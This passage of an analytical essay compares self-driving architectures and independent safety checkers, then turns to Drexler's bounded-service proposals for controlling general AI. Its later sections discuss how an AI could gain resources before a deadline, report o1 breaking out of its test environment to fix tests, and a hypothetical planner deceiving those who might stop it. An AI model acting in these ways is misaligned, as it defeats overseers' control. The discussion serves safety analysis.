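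The second complaint from Tesla's engineers was that people cannot write down what they want from a driver. Elluswamy's usual example is a large puddle on a two-way road, where two sensible rules, staying out of the oncoming lane and avoiding puddles, conflict. The right choice depends on the size of the puddle, whether anything is coming, and whether the view ahead is long enough to tell. In the video he showed, the view was clear and the car drove around the puddle.

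An engineer can add a third rule to settle that case, but each new rule can conflict with the existing ones. A hundred rules have 4,950 possible pairs, and a thousand have nearly half a million. Most pairs never conflict, but someone still has to find the ones that do. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (Nebot and Berrio Perez, 2026) describes engineers spending years adding special cases for situations that human drivers handle without thinking. It reports that the first fully end-to-end version of Tesla's system, released in 2024, removed thousands of lines of such code. Even ordinary braking involves a preference between slowing early and gently and slowing late and hard, and Elluswamy points out that the comfortable amount of braking varies with speed and situation.

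The argument is convincing against hand-written rules, but a modular system does not have to use them. Kendall admits in Sequoia Capital's *How End-to-End Learning Created Autonomous Driving 2.0* that it would be unfair to say his competitors rely on such rules today, because nearly all of them use deep learning within each component. A separate planning module could learn the puddle trade-off from human drivers, as long as the interface passed it information about puddles and visibility. The chicken example supports Tesla's case better, because the information the planner would need is hard to specify.

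Elluswamy also argues that a single network has more predictable timing. Tesla's network issues a command 36 times a second, and a network of fixed size takes nearly the same time to compute each one. Conventional code that branches may take longer in complicated scenes, where a delay often matters most.

### More data, and what the companies claim for it

Tesla and Wayve's broadest argument draws on "The Bitter Lesson", an essay by the computer scientist Richard Sutton. In Understanding AI's summary, the lesson is that the best results often come from scaling up simple architectures. On this view, structure that engineers add by hand helps at first but later holds the system back. Elluswamy regularly says that Tesla's design follows the lesson.

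He also acknowledges how hard the learning problem is. Thirty seconds of video from all of a Tesla's cameras, with the other inputs, comes to roughly two billion tokens (the pieces into which a network divides its input). The network must turn these into two numbers, one for steering and one for acceleration, and it can do so wrongly in a great many ways. For example, it might brake because tree branches are moving, if branches happened to move whenever the drivers in its training data braked.

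Tesla's answer is the size of its fleet, which Elluswamy says can produce 500 years of driving, or about 4.4 million hours, every day. Mobileye's target is one failure in 10 million hours, and a fleet of that size would encounter an event that rare about every two days, or 160 times a year. It would encounter a one-in-a-billion-hours event, the aviation limit for a catastrophic failure, fewer than twice a year. So the fleet probably helps a lot with events that happen once in 10 million hours, if Tesla's software recognises them and saves the recordings. A system would have to generalise to the rarer events from very few examples or none.

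Both companies claim that their networks do generalise. Many of these claims rest on the word of their executives.

| Claim | Company | Support offered |
|---|---|---|
| The software drove in China after training on no Chinese data | Tesla | Video clips in a talk |
| Modular systems have a low performance ceiling | Tesla | Elluswamy's account of Tesla's own experience |
| The network brakes for a skidding car before it hits the barrier | Tesla | One recorded incident |
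| Safety and comfort are almost the same in every country | Wayve | Kendall's statement in an interview |
| Each new country needs exponentially less data | Wayve | Kendall's account, with a mention of published results |

The skidding car is an impressive case because, according to Elluswamy, the Tesla was already slowing at about 4 metres per second squared while the car ahead was still moving out of its lane. But a safety claim is about how often a system fails, which one video can't show. Tesla also says its software makes driving about twice as safe, a claim that depends on crash records.

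In Sequoia Capital's interview, Kendall said that Wayve first drove in Tokyo only four months before journalists rode in a Nissan there. He said that moving from Britain to the United States took hundreds of hours of new data to get within 10 per cent of its best performance, and that Germany needed less because the network had already learned to drive on the right. His admission that road signs and local driving customs transferred less well than safety and comfort makes the rest of his account somewhat more believable. Wayve's interest in generalisation is partly commercial, since it can't afford to build a separate network for every car maker.

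To show that scale favours a single network, someone would have to plot both its error and a modular system's error against the amount of data and computing. Neither Elluswamy nor Kendall offered such a comparison. Separately trained detectors and planners also improve with more data, so the single network has to overtake them, and that may take far more data than anyone can collect.

Kendall himself does not think scale is sufficient. He said that with unlimited data, a network would amount to a lookup table, which is neither affordable nor technically feasible. He also said Wayve cannot simply add data and hope the network's mistakes go away. This is fairly close to Mobileye's position, but Kendall concludes instead that researchers should find more efficient ways to train networks, such as using scenes simulated by a generative model.

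### Bad habits and hidden rules

A network trained to imitate people will also imitate their faults. Elluswamy has argued that training on human driving gives a car human values, but in June 2026 he called some human drivers dangerous and said they "do horrible things for no good reason". Both claims can be true, but then somebody has to decide which drivers the network should copy. In Mobileye's example of the rolling stops, that decision became a rule for selecting recordings.

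The usual reply is that imitation is only the first stage of training. Nebot and Berrio Perez describe a second stage, reinforcement learning, in which the network is trained on rare and simulated situations and rewarded for safe behaviour. A network trained to imitate human drivers reproduces their biases, but rewarding safety directly could make it drive better than they do. For this second stage, Tesla has built another network that generates the next video frames from the current video and a steering or pedal command. The driving network responds to those frames with another command, and the cycle repeats.

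But rewards also need rules. When an audience member asked whether Tesla penalises collisions in its simulator, Elluswamy said yes, and that a learned model or explicit collision checks could do the scoring. Explicit checks are hand-written code, and if that code doesn't cover thin poles, the network may learn that hitting one carries no penalty.

Even so, a rule in training seems easier to write than a rule in the car. Engineers can penalize collisions without listing puddles, chickens or the oncoming lane, because the network learns to avoid the penalty. They can also run the collision check slowly, on large computers, and correct it before the next round of training. Mobileye is right that hand-written rules remain in an end-to-end system, but there are probably fewer of them, and they specify results more than methods. A mistake in one of these rules is harder to trace, however, because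 it leaves no faulty line of code in the car.

The risk that a network will learn the wrong cause is harder to answer. In *A Debate About the Soul of Autonomous Driving*, the blogger qwagrox gives the example of a network that learns to brake whenever it sees brake lights, though in most recordings the real reason to brake was a red traffic light further ahead. More recordings of the same kind would strengthen the mistake. The network needs exceptions, such as a driver ahead who brakes for no reason while the light is green, so Tesla's selection of unusual events matters more than its total mileage. Elluswamy also thinks it helps to make the network reconstruct the scene in three dimensions, because it then has to learn which pixels belong to which vehicle.

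### How single the single networks are

That reconstruction is an intermediate representation, or something close to one. Elluswamy says Tesla's network can also produce outputs for other vehicles, traffic lights and road edges, as well as plain-language explanations of its decisions, although only the steering and acceleration commands drive the car. Mobileye's executives had guessed in 2024 that the network had such extra outputs. Guan and colleagues consider extra tasks like these one of the main reasons that modern end-to-end systems work at all. They distinguish outputs used only during training from those still available while the car is driving. Only the second kind could help anyone monitor the car on the road, and Tesla detaches at least some of its outputs before the car drives to save time.

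Tesla also runs its networks on two chips with separate power supplies. The chips check each other, and either can take over if the other fails. But if both run the same network, a scene that causes an error on one will cause the same error on the other, which makes the network a source of common-cause failure.

Wayve's design also looks less uniform on closer inspection. Kendall told Sequoia Capital that hybrids of learned networks and hand-written rules often combine the worst of both, but Wayve's own architecture diagram includes a "safety expert sub-system". The newsletter Understanding AI, which noticed the sub-system, could find no details of how it works. It suspects that Tesla and Wayve play down the modularity of their systems because investors like the simpler story. Waymo has tested a single research model, EMMA, that turns camera images into planned paths. EMMA handled some complicated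 scenes well, but its spatial reasoning was poor and it needed too much computing power. Dolgov called the approach easy to start with and "wildly inadequate" for full autonomy, though this judgement favours the design his company sells.

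## The case for a learned core with an independent checker

Waymo used to run many small models, such as one to detect pedestrians and another to tell when a traffic light turned green. In Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), Srikanth Thirumalai, its vice-president of onboard software, dismisses that kind of design as "modular spaghetti" and argues for fewer, larger models. But Waymo still doesn't rely on one network alone. An independent checker in the car tests every path that the learned part proposes. General Motors (GM) described a similar design in March 2026, in *Compound AI: The architecture for safe, scalable autonomy*.

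Both companies want the core to learn as much as it can from data, and they want safety to depend partly on something other than the core.

### What Waymo and GM build

Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving*, from December 2025, describes a core with two encoders. One combines camera, lidar and radar data for fast reactions. The other is a vision-language model, a network that handles both images and text, which Waymo trained using Google's Gemini to interpret rare scenes. In Waymo's example, a vehicle is burning on the road ahead, and the second encoder can prompt the car to turn round or take another route even though the lanes around the fire may be clear. A "World Decoder" uses the output of both encoders to predict what other road users will do and to generate the car's path.

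The parts exchange embeddings, which are long lists of learned numbers, and readable descriptions of objects and the road layout. Engineers train all the parts together. The embeddings resolve much of Tesla's complaint about interfaces, because the planner is not limited to the readable descriptions. A checker can still test a path against those descriptions.

GM compares this kind of design with three others.

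| Design | Data needed | Inspection and validation | Safety assurance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modular | Little | Straightforward | Strong |
| Pure end-to-end | A lot | Difficult | Difficult |
| End-to-end with guardrails | A lot | Difficult | Better than pure end-to-end, still difficult |
| Compound AI | Less than pure end-to-end | Easier, through readable outputs | Potentially stronger than pure end-to-end |

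These are GM's opinions of its own design and its rivals', unsupported by measurements. The third row is the most useful. In it, GM does not consider adding a checker to an opaque network enough, because engineers still need to see why the network proposed a bad path. GM also presents the design as a solution for "99% of everyday autonomous driving" and leaves the rare cases to other research, although a checker would matter most in those cases.

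Waymo makes a stronger claim. Thirumalai told Axios that pure end-to-end systems could not meet the company's safety bar at the scale at which it operates (*Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving*). He said the best models still hallucinate and a car has no refresh button. The article gives no figures for the systems that fell short. It also notes that the standards Waymo wants regulators to adopt would favour the company because of its head start.

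### Using a simple program to guard a complicated one

The idea of a checker is much older than either company's cars. *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, 1995) described Simplex, a design for factories and defence systems whose owners were afraid to update their software. The usual protection, running copies on several computers and taking a majority vote, did not help. If engineers upgrade a minority of the copies, the old ones outvote them and the upgrade has no effect, but if they upgrade a majority, a single bug can bring down the whole system. Simplex instead lets the new software run the plant while older, trusted software stands by. In one demonstration, audience members could insert bugs into a program balancing a pendulum upright, and the control never got worse than the trusted software could provide.

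*Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) explains the principle with a sorting program. Suppose engineers have a slow method, bubble sort, that they have proved correct, and a fast, complicated one that they cannot verify. They run the fast one but allow it only to move items, never to add, change or delete them. When it finishes, a simple check goes through the list once to confirm that it is in order. If the list is out of order or late, they use bubble sort instead, so the output is always correct, however bad the fast program is.

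A learned core with an independent checker is attractive because checking an answer can take much less computation than finding it. Checking that a list of 10,000 items is sorted takes 9,999 comparisons, while sorting it with a basic bubble sort may take about 50 million.

A car has no equivalent of a correctly sorted list. Sha recognised that engineers often cannot tell whether a control command is correct, so Simplex asks whether the trusted controller could still cope with the state that the command would lead to. The design needs four things:

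- an untrusted controller, which performs well but which nobody can fully verify;
- a trusted controller, which is simple and may perform much worse;
- a monitor, which decides which of the two is in charge;
- a recoverable set, meaning all the states from which the trusted controller can still keep the system safe.

*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026), which still relies on Simplex, points out that the trusted controller does not have to do the same job as the untrusted one. For the highway car, staying in lane and braking might be enough. But Sha required that faults in the complicated software be unable to corrupt the trusted controller, that it always run on time, and that it work correctly despite every fault the designers have considered. His example from practice was the Boeing 777, whose secondary flight controller used the well-understood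 control laws of the older 747.

### Why the monitor must switch early

Suppose the highway car is approaching a stationary queue at 20 metres per second. Its trusted controller takes half a second to react and then brakes at 4 metres per second squared. The car travels 10 metres before the brakes act and another 20² / (2 × 4) = 50 metres while braking, so it needs 60 metres to stop. At this speed, the recoverable set is every gap of at least 60 metres.

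If the monitor doesn't switch to the trusted controller until the gap is 40 metres, the car will still hit the queue at about 45 kilometres an hour, even if the controller works as designed. The monitor therefore has to switch while the car is inside the recoverable set, because after that the trusted controller can no longer prevent a crash.

Even checking the current gap is not quite enough. Suppose the monitor runs ten times a second. It measures a gap of 61 metres and leaves the network in charge. A tenth of a second later the gap is 59 metres, and the monitor is too late. It needs either a margin of at least 2 metres or a prediction of the next state. In symbols, if *x* is the current state, *u* the proposed command, *f*(*x*, *u*) the state that follows and *R* the recoverable set, the monitor should allow *u* only if

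*f*(*x*, *u*) ∈ *R*.

A car that starts inside *R* therefore stays there. Every command the monitor allows leads to another state in *R*, and if the monitor rejects a command, the trusted controller takes over from a state it can handle. This guarantee holds however the untrusted controller works, even if it is a network that nobody understands, but it depends on knowing *x*, *f* and *R*.

### A following distance with a proof

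Mobileye worked out the recoverable set in detail for one car following another. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) proposed a set of rules called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), which do not depend on how the car's software works. A checker could therefore apply them to a single network as easily as to Mobileye's own planner.

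The distance rule assumes a bad sequence of events. The car in front brakes as hard as it can. The car behind keeps accelerating throughout its reaction time, then brakes only as hard as its designers can guarantee. The smallest safe gap is

*d* = *v*ᵣ*ρ* + ½*aρ*² + (*v*ᵣ + *aρ*)² / 2*b*ᵣ − *v*𝒻² / 2*b*𝒻,

or zero if the result is negative. Here *v*ᵣ and *v*𝒻 are the speeds of the rear and front cars, *ρ* is the reaction time, *a* is the rear car's greatest acceleration during that time, *b*ᵣ is its guaranteed braking, and *b*𝒻 is the hardest braking expected from the front car.

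Let both cars travel at 20 metres a second, with a reaction time of 0.5 seconds, an acceleration of 2 metres per second squared, and braking of 4 for the rear car and 8 for the front car. Then

*d* = 10 + 0.25 + 55.125 − 25 = 40.375 metres.

The first two terms are the distance the rear car covers while reacting. It is then travelling at 21 metres a second and needs about 55 metres to stop, while the front car stops in 25. The resulting gap of about 40.4 metres happens to be almost exactly two seconds. At 30 metres a second the formula gives 79 metres, or 2.6 seconds, so a car two seconds behind would be too close at that speed.

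When the gap becomes unsafe, the rear car may keep accelerating, within the assumed limit, for no longer than the reaction time. It must then brake at the guaranteed rate until the gap is safe again or it has stopped. The proof is an induction over time, like the Simplex argument above. If the car starts with a safe gap and always follows this rule, it can never hit the car in front, provided the assumptions hold. The rule also takes little computation in heavy traffic, because the car can calculate an acceleration limit for each nearby vehicle separately and obey the lowest. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023), a formal verification study of these rules, states a second safety theorem for cars moving towards each other.

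The proof for even this simple case had a gap, because it assumed that the front car can brake harder than the rear one. Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019), in *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World*, found that when the rear car has the better brakes, the formula can miss a collision partway through the stop. Swapping the two braking figures in the example gives a safe distance of zero, because the rear car would stop well short of the front car's final position. But the rear car would first gain about 1.9 metres on the front car while both were moving, so it would crash if it started any closer than that. The paper's corrected formula adds a term for this case. Intel, which owned Mobileye at the time, paid for the research and deserves credit for the error being published.

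### Two machines in Pisa

Some of the most detailed published tests of Simplex with neural networks come from a group at the Scuola Superiore Sant'Anna in Pisa. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (Nesti, Salamini and colleagues, 2025) describes tests on a balancing pendulum and a small wheeled rover. In both, the network and the trusted software ran on the same computer, separated by a hypervisor, which divides one machine into isolated virtual ones.

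The pendulum is a rod that a motor-driven arm must keep upright. The researchers estimated the recoverable set for a simple trusted controller and converted it into a single instability index, which is 0 when the rod is balanced and 1 at the edge of the estimated set. When the index reaches 1, the monitor switches control from the network to the trusted controller. It switches back only when the index falls below 0.1, so that the two controllers don't keep alternating. In one test, somebody pushed the rod, the network began to lose control of it, and the monitor switched in time for the trusted controller to restore the balance.

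The monitor checked the rod's current state, not its predicted next state. The researchers knew that a guarantee requires the prediction, but left it out because computing time was limited and their estimate of the recoverable set was cautious. They report that this omission never caused a problem in extensive experiments. They also tested the edge of the estimated set in simulation, varying the physical parameters by 5 per cent, and found no state there from which the trusted controller failed to recover the rod. They acknowledge that this sampling does not provide an absolute guarantee.

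The rover drove a 20-metre course in a laboratory corridor. Its monitor used lidar to measure the distance to obstacles. As they came closer, it limited the speed to 1.5 metres a second, then to 1 metre a second, and then triggered a full stop that a person had to acknowledge. When someone threw a cardboard box in front of the rover, the monitor triggered a stop within 100 milliseconds. The researchers also simulated an attack that doubled the network's speed commands. The monitor cut the speed near the walls, and the rover reached the end without an emergency stop.

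These demonstrations show that the mechanism works, but the paper gives no failure rates. The networks were also tiny. The pendulum's had 769 adjustable numbers, and the rover's received the corridor as three distances. The difference between the two machines is perhaps more informative than either result. The researchers could calculate a recoverable set for the pendulum from equations. For the rover, which is much more like a car in town, they had to find the speed limits by experiment, partly because its wheels slid on the floor.

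### When the checker shares the core's eyesight

The proofs assume that the checker's information about the world is correct. The detector left the possible pedestrian between two parked vans off its list, so a checker that uses the same list will approve the car's speed as if the street were empty. If the detector reports a gap of 60 metres when the real gap is 40, the checker will calculate that the car has nearly 20 metres to spare.

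GM's design allows its guardrails and its planner to use the same perception outputs. Waymo calls its validation layer independent, but the World Decoder that generates the car's path also produces "signals for trajectory validation". The layer therefore seems to get at least some of its information from the model it checks, so the two could fail together. Such a checker is still worth having because it can catch a planner that steers towards a lorry the core has detected, though it cannot catch the core's failure to detect the lorry.

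An obvious remedy is to give the checker its own sensor. Nesti and colleagues used only lidar on the trusted side, because lidar measures distance directly and may not need a neural network to interpret it. However, the rover's network steered by the same lidar readings and used the camera only to recognise a printed code at the end of the course, so a faulty lidar would have given both the network and the checker bad data. On a road, a checker that relied on lidar alone might also detect an object but be unable to distinguish a rock from an empty bag.

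Taking more measurements does not fully solve this either. Koopman and colleagues note that any run of readings has some chance of being badly wrong. Taking enough readings to reduce that chance to aviation levels may not be feasible when the car has to react in a fraction of a second.

### The price of caution

The safe distance also depends on how hard the car in front might brake, which the car behind cannot predict. If engineers assume no limit, the last term in the formula disappears and the gap in the example grows from 40.4 to 65.4 metres. The car then treats every vehicle ahead as already stationary. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues concede that traffic could not flow normally like this, and they want regulators to choose reasonable values. Other drivers would probably keep moving into such a large gap, making the car brake each time.

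Koopman and colleagues calculated the safe gap between two cars travelling at 25 metres a second under a range of conditions. They expressed braking as a fraction of *g*, the acceleration due to gravity.

| Rear car's guaranteed braking | Front car's hardest braking | Safe gap |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 to 1.0 *g* | 0.7 to 1.0 *g* | 40.5 m |
| 0.3 to 0.4 *g* | 0.7 to 1.0 *g* | 100.1 m |
| 0.05 to 0.1 *g*, as on ice | 0.7 to 1.0 *g* | 695.3 m |
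| 0.05 to 0.1 *g*, as on ice | Over 1 *g*, with no upper limit | 727.2 m |

A checker with one setting for all conditions would have to keep the car about 700 metres back, even on a dry summer day, in case of ice. One solution is to split the operational design domain into many small sets of conditions, such as a flat, dry, divided highway at 54 to 56 miles an hour, and prove a safe distance for each. The car then selects the set that appears to match its current conditions. It might switch to a more cautious set before a bridge in near-freezing weather, even if it has detected no ice.

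This makes the checker usable, but the proof now holds only if the car has chosen correctly. Koopman and colleagues anticipate the objection that this only moves the uncertainty, and reply that it is easier to deal with in its new form. That seems right for weather and road maps, which change slowly, but is less convincing for a patch of ice that only one car's tyres touch.

The Pisa rover shows how this pressure can weaken a safety argument. Its corridor was only about two metres wide, and cautious zones at the sides would have caused many false stops, so the researchers made them smaller. They argued this was safe because the network could never command more than 1 metre a second. But the network was supposed to be the untrusted part, and the simulated attack removed that limit. The rover got through the one attack run that the paper plots, but the design's safety had come to depend on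 the network's behaviour.

### Hazards with no simple safe action

Simplex works best when the trusted controller always has a simple, safe action available. The rover can stop at any moment. A car usually can too, but stopping in a fast lane may cause a crash. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues point out that a car surrounded by other vehicles on a highway cannot guarantee its own safety, whatever it does. A rule against ever being in that position would keep the car off the road. They therefore promise only that a car following RSS will not cause a crash, though it could still be in one caused by others.

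Braking can also be the wrong choice. Mobileye's *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* gives the example of an object that appears suddenly in the car's path. The car should swerve into the next lane if it can do so without causing another collision, even if that breaks a rule about lane markings. A checker that strictly enforced lane markings would block this manoeuvre. To allow it, the checker must detect whether the next lane is free and predict what the drivers in it are about to do, which requires much of the perception and prediction that made the core too complicated to trust.

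Both cars can follow the rules and still collide. Koopman and colleagues describe a steep valley with ice at the bottom. The rear car has left a large gap, but it hits the ice halfway down and slides. The front car, which has already slid across the valley floor and partly up the other side, now slides backwards into it. The trusted controller could not prevent the collision at that point. The rear car would have had to slow down before the hill, and the checker could have made it do so only if it had information about the ice.

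### A checker that is itself learned

Waymo handles these difficulties differently from Simplex. Thirumalai describes Waymo's validation layer as "AI-based". The layer tests paths against fixed physical limits and traffic laws, but he writes that it also uses reinforcement learning and reasoning inspired by generative AI. Waymo does not explain why, but one possible reason, as in the swerving example, is that some decisions take judgement that is hard to put into a formula, such as whether a car may cross a line to avoid an obstacle or obey a police officer instead of a traffic light.

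Sha's argument, however, depends on the checker being simple enough to verify. If the checker is also a learned model, engineers have to test it to estimate how often it fails, as they do for the core. Thirumalai's remark that even the best models hallucinate applies to it too. Nesti and colleagues mention that engineers can train a neural network to estimate the recoverable set, but advise certifying the network's behaviour in some way before the monitor relies on it.

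A learned checker could still be useful if it can only reject paths and cannot overrule a small fixed check that runs after it. The fixed check would enforce limits like the safe following distance, and its proof would still hold for the hazards it covers, as long as the measurements were right. The learned checker could stop some of the dangerous paths that no formula describes. Waymo's phrase "hard backstop" may mean something like this, but the company's description doesn't make clear which checks are fixed, which are learned, and which makes the final decision.

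## The case for bounded services instead of one general agent

A car has one job, so its engineers can specify fairly exactly what it must never do, such as follow another car too closely. A general-purpose AI system may translate a contract and then plan a chemical plant, so nobody can write an equivalent rule for it. Its developers can give one agent broad goals and let it work out the rest, or they can give many systems one bounded task each.

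The best-known case for bounded tasks is Eric Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), which proposed a model called Comprehensive AI Services. Earlier studies of very capable AI had mostly imagined a single rational agent pursuing its own goal. Drexler thought this picture came from idealised models of human decision-makers and did not match how AI develops in practice, where researchers build systems to perform particular tasks.

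### Bounded results, resources and time

In a 2019 summary of Drexler's report, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah defines a service as an AI system that performs a task within fixed limits on its output, resources and time. Superhuman translation would count, even though it requires detailed knowledge of engineering, history and science, because the limits apply to the task and not to the system's knowledge.

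A collection of such services could cover tasks that no existing service performs, because creating a service is itself a task. Today researchers do this by picking a problem, defining a range of possible solutions, choosing an objective and running an optimiser. If AI takes over those steps, the result is a service that makes services. Suppose a hospital wants to predict which of its pumps will fail next, and no service does this. The service-making service trains a model on the maintenance records, tests it, hands it over and stops. With this service, the collection can perform any task, which makes it general, although no part of it has a goal that outlasts its own task.

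AI could still improve quickly this way. Research services would produce better components, which would go into better research services, without any system rewriting itself. Drexler did not claim that the result would be safe by default. His report has a chapter on the risks of services, which include helping people build dangerous agents.

### An ammonia plant in five roles

Translating a contract is an easy job to give a bounded service. For long jobs that combine many skills, such as building a factory or developing a drug, Drexler's *The Open Agency Model* (2023) proposes separating the roles that a single agent would combine. His *Role Architectures* (2023), published soon afterwards, lists these roles as proposing, evaluating, selecting, enacting and updating plans.

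Suppose a company wants an ammonia plant within three years for $400 million.

| Role | Who fills it | What they do |
|---|---|---|
| Proposing | Several generative models | Take the goal, site and budget as a prompt and write 40 outline plans, most of which the company will discard |
| Evaluating | Other models, with engineers | Compare the plans for cost, delay and the danger of a leak |
| Choosing | The company's managers | Pick one plan, using the evaluations |
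| Acting | Many agents with small tasks | Order the compressors or schedule the cranes, each with its own budget and deadline |
| Checking | Separate monitoring models and auditors | Compare results with the plan and send problems back for revision |

Suppose the best-looking plan puts an ammonia tank upwind of a school. If a single agent ran the project, that detail might stay inside its reasoning until contractors poured the concrete. In Drexler's arrangement, the plan has to be written down because other systems must read it to act on it, so an evaluator can find the tank on the site drawing. If the evaluators and managers all miss it, the monitoring models can still catch it, because the agents carry out the plan in small steps. Drexler assumes that models usually do roughly what people want but occasionally make serious mistakes, so he limits how much depends on any one proposal or action.

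A reader commenting on *The Open Agency Model* doubted that choosing among proposals contributes much. Picking one plan out of 40 conveys log₂ 40, or about 5.3 bits, of information about what the company wants. Even picking one out of four billion would convey only 32 bits, or 4 bytes, while a serious plan takes up at least kilobytes. Nearly everything in the chosen plan therefore comes from the model that wrote it, including details that nobody thought to compare. The commenter suggested repeated rounds of feedback instead. This seems right, and it means the ammonia plant's safety depends more on detailed evaluation and revision than on the managers' choice.

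### Strong models in limited roles

The proposal to use bounded services does not require keeping AI weak. Drexler wrote that "division of labor does not imply division of competence", and that arbitrarily capable models could fill any or all of the roles. The same model could fill several roles with different prompts.

In *"Reframing Superintelligence" + LLMs + 4 years* (2023), Eric Drexler wrote that he had expected specialised systems to provide specialised services, but language models showed that one general system could translate, summarise and write code. He thinks this strengthens the case for bounded services, because a new role may now need only a new prompt. He argues that separate roles are still worth having when one model can do everything, because the model can help to design the roles and then fill them, so the extra transparency takes little extra work.

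But filling every role with one model makes the roles less independent. Suppose three critics each miss a dangerous flaw one time in ten. If their mistakes are independent, all three miss it one time in 1,000 (0.1³). If they are copies of one model, and half of each critic's misses come from a blind spot in that model, all three miss it at least one time in 20. This is common-cause failure again, and it makes a missed flaw at least 50 times more frequent. Drexler asks for diverse critics and believes that different training and prompts can make them diverse enough. Experiments with groups of language-model agents could partly test this.

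### What a deadline does to the motive for power

Drexler argues that a system with a bounded goal has less reason to seek power, and that dividing a system into services enforces the bounds. Either claim could be true without the other, though people often treat them as one.

The claim about motive answers an older worry, that almost any long-term goal gives an agent reason to gather money, computers and influence, since these help with nearly everything. Drexler argues that they are worth little to a system whose goal ends soon. Suppose an agent has *T* days to do as much work as it can. It could spend the first *s* days gaining control of extra computers and then work *k* times as fast. The detour pays only if

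*k*(*T* − *s*) > *T*, which means *T* > *ks*/(*k* − 1).

If the takeover lasts three days and doubles the agent's speed, the threshold is six days. With a five-day deadline, the agent would get four days' worth of work done instead of five, so it would have no reason to try. With a 30-day deadline, it would get 54 days' worth done instead of 30. A deadline therefore removes the motive only when it is short compared with the time needed to gain power. Shah's summary includes the same exception, for subgoals that help before time runs out. A more capable agent also needs a tighter deadline. If it could take over the computers in half a day, the threshold would fall to one day.

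Developers can raise the threshold for going outside a task's limits by penalising resource use and any effects outside the task, as Drexler recommends. That works only if training produces a system that gives weight to those penalties. According to *Aren't AIs just tools?*, from the companion site to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, engineers cannot make AIs into docile tools just by wishing for it, and training AIs to be more effective tends to make them behave more like agents. The site mentions OpenAI's o1 model, which broke out of its test environment to fix broken tests. A test is a bounded task, so this looks like a case in which going outside the limits was useful before the task ended.

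A bounded task can also produce an unbounded plan. In the comments on Shah's summary, the cryptographer Wei Dai imagined asking a planning service to cure cancer. The service might finish on time and return a plan that involved human extinction and deceiving anyone who might stop it. Dai assumed a builder in a hurry had removed human review. Shah conceded the point and said the dangerous subgoals had moved "one level up", from the service into its plan. He thought they would be easier to deal with there but admitted he couldn't really say why.

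One reason to prefer bounded services might be that people can read a plan before anyone acts on it, but the reviewers provide that protection, not the planner's deadline. *Tools want to become agents* adds that the best plan may be to use the planning system itself as an agent, because it is probably its owner's most capable resource.

### Who enforces the limits

The case for structural limits does not depend on what a system is trying to do. If an agent that buys compressors for an ammonia plant has $2 million in its account, and the bank refuses overdrafts, the agent cannot spend $3 million whatever its goal is. Drexler also wants most services to be episodic, meaning each task starts from the same fixed state with no memory of the last one. That makes it hard for a service to build a hidden plan over many tasks. Monitors can also record which other services each one calls.

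Another commenter on Drexler's proposal saw no reason why developers could not give a single agent time and budget limits too, and accused him of comparing his design with a straw man. The objection is correct, but it matters what enforces the limits. If the company hands the whole ammonia project to one agent and writes the $400 million and three-year limits into its instructions, the limits hold only as long as the agent follows those instructions. The limits are much firmer if a bank and a separate shutdown program enforce them, but the company has then put separately specified components around the agent, making the system a learned core with an independent checker for money and time.

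Services still have an advantage because each has its own, smaller limit. The single agent could waste the whole $400 million before reaching its limit, while the compressor buyer can waste only $2 million. However, somebody has to set and connect hundreds of these limits, and each one can be wrong, just as engineers can define a car's operational design domain incorrectly.

Memory makes enforcement harder, but some tasks need it, such as building a library of engineering designs over many sessions. *Role Architectures* recommends storing that knowledge in a form people can audit, but concedes that trade-offs between safety and capability may make this difficult.

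The limits also apply only to each service, not to the system as a whole. If each one-week task triggers the next, a hundred of them can add up to a two-year campaign that no single service was pursuing. Drexler accepts that the whole system may still develop a tendency to gather resources through something like natural selection, because services that attract bigger budgets would spread whether or not any of them had that goal.

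### Tasks that do not divide

Richard Ngo's main objection in *Comments on CAIS* (2019) is that more powerful services are harder to make safe individually, but weaker ones are harder to combine into a system that competes with a single agent.

Ngo used the essay he was writing as an example. To write it, he had to keep in mind an overall impression of Drexler's ideas, formed through conversations and reading and revised as he wrote. He could not see how to split that understanding between services, or how an understanding service would pass it to a writing service. He did not object to modules as such, but he thought learned interfaces would outperform those that people specify, or can even understand, because people are not clever enough to find the best ones themselves. Tesla's engineers made much the same complaint about the boundary between perception and planning.

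Language models have since made part of this easier to answer. One model can hold the whole impression and write the whole essay, as long as the essay is only a proposal for others to check. The roles then divide authority while one model keeps the full understanding. This works for an essay but less well for the ammonia plant, where the tank's position depends on the wind, the pipes and the emergency plan. If the written plan omits the reason for the position, an agent that moves the tank 20 metres to make room for a crane may not account for these factors. Giving this answer also means accepting the first half of Ngo's dilemma, since every important role now contains a powerful model that somebody has to make safe.

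Ngo worried most about the service that coordinates the others. It would need broad knowledge of the world and would have to handle tasks of almost any length, so it is the hardest one to keep bounded. Drexler would leave the main choices to people, but Ngo expected companies to remove those people. Once a chief executive can't improve on an AI's advice, the firm has little reason to keep the executive, and the AI may then get an unbounded goal such as maximising shareholder value. According to Ngo, Drexler agreed that this was dangerous and considered it more relevant than other threats.

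Ngo also agreed with much of the proposal. He found it plausible that services would replace people in most intellectually difficult jobs well before anyone built a single superhuman system, and he thought a superintelligence made of services was much less likely to cause an existential catastrophe. He still wanted researchers to concentrate on agents, partly because a large risk is easier to reduce. Cutting a 50 per cent risk by a tenth removes five percentage points, while cutting a 5 per cent risk by nine tenths removes only four and a half.

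The economist Robin Hanson defended Drexler in *How Lumpy AI Services?* by comparing services to firms. Firms tend to grow only where tasks need tight coordination or are hard to buy under contract, which Marx and Engels missed when they predicted that capitalism would end in a few giant monopolies. Hanson thinks Drexler's critics make the same mistake about software and overestimate how much of it has to be in one piece. The comparison is useful but imperfect, because a firm that buys its rivals still has to coordinate thousands of separate people, whereas one model can learn many jobs at once and use what it learns from one in the others.

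### Whether one trained system wins anyway

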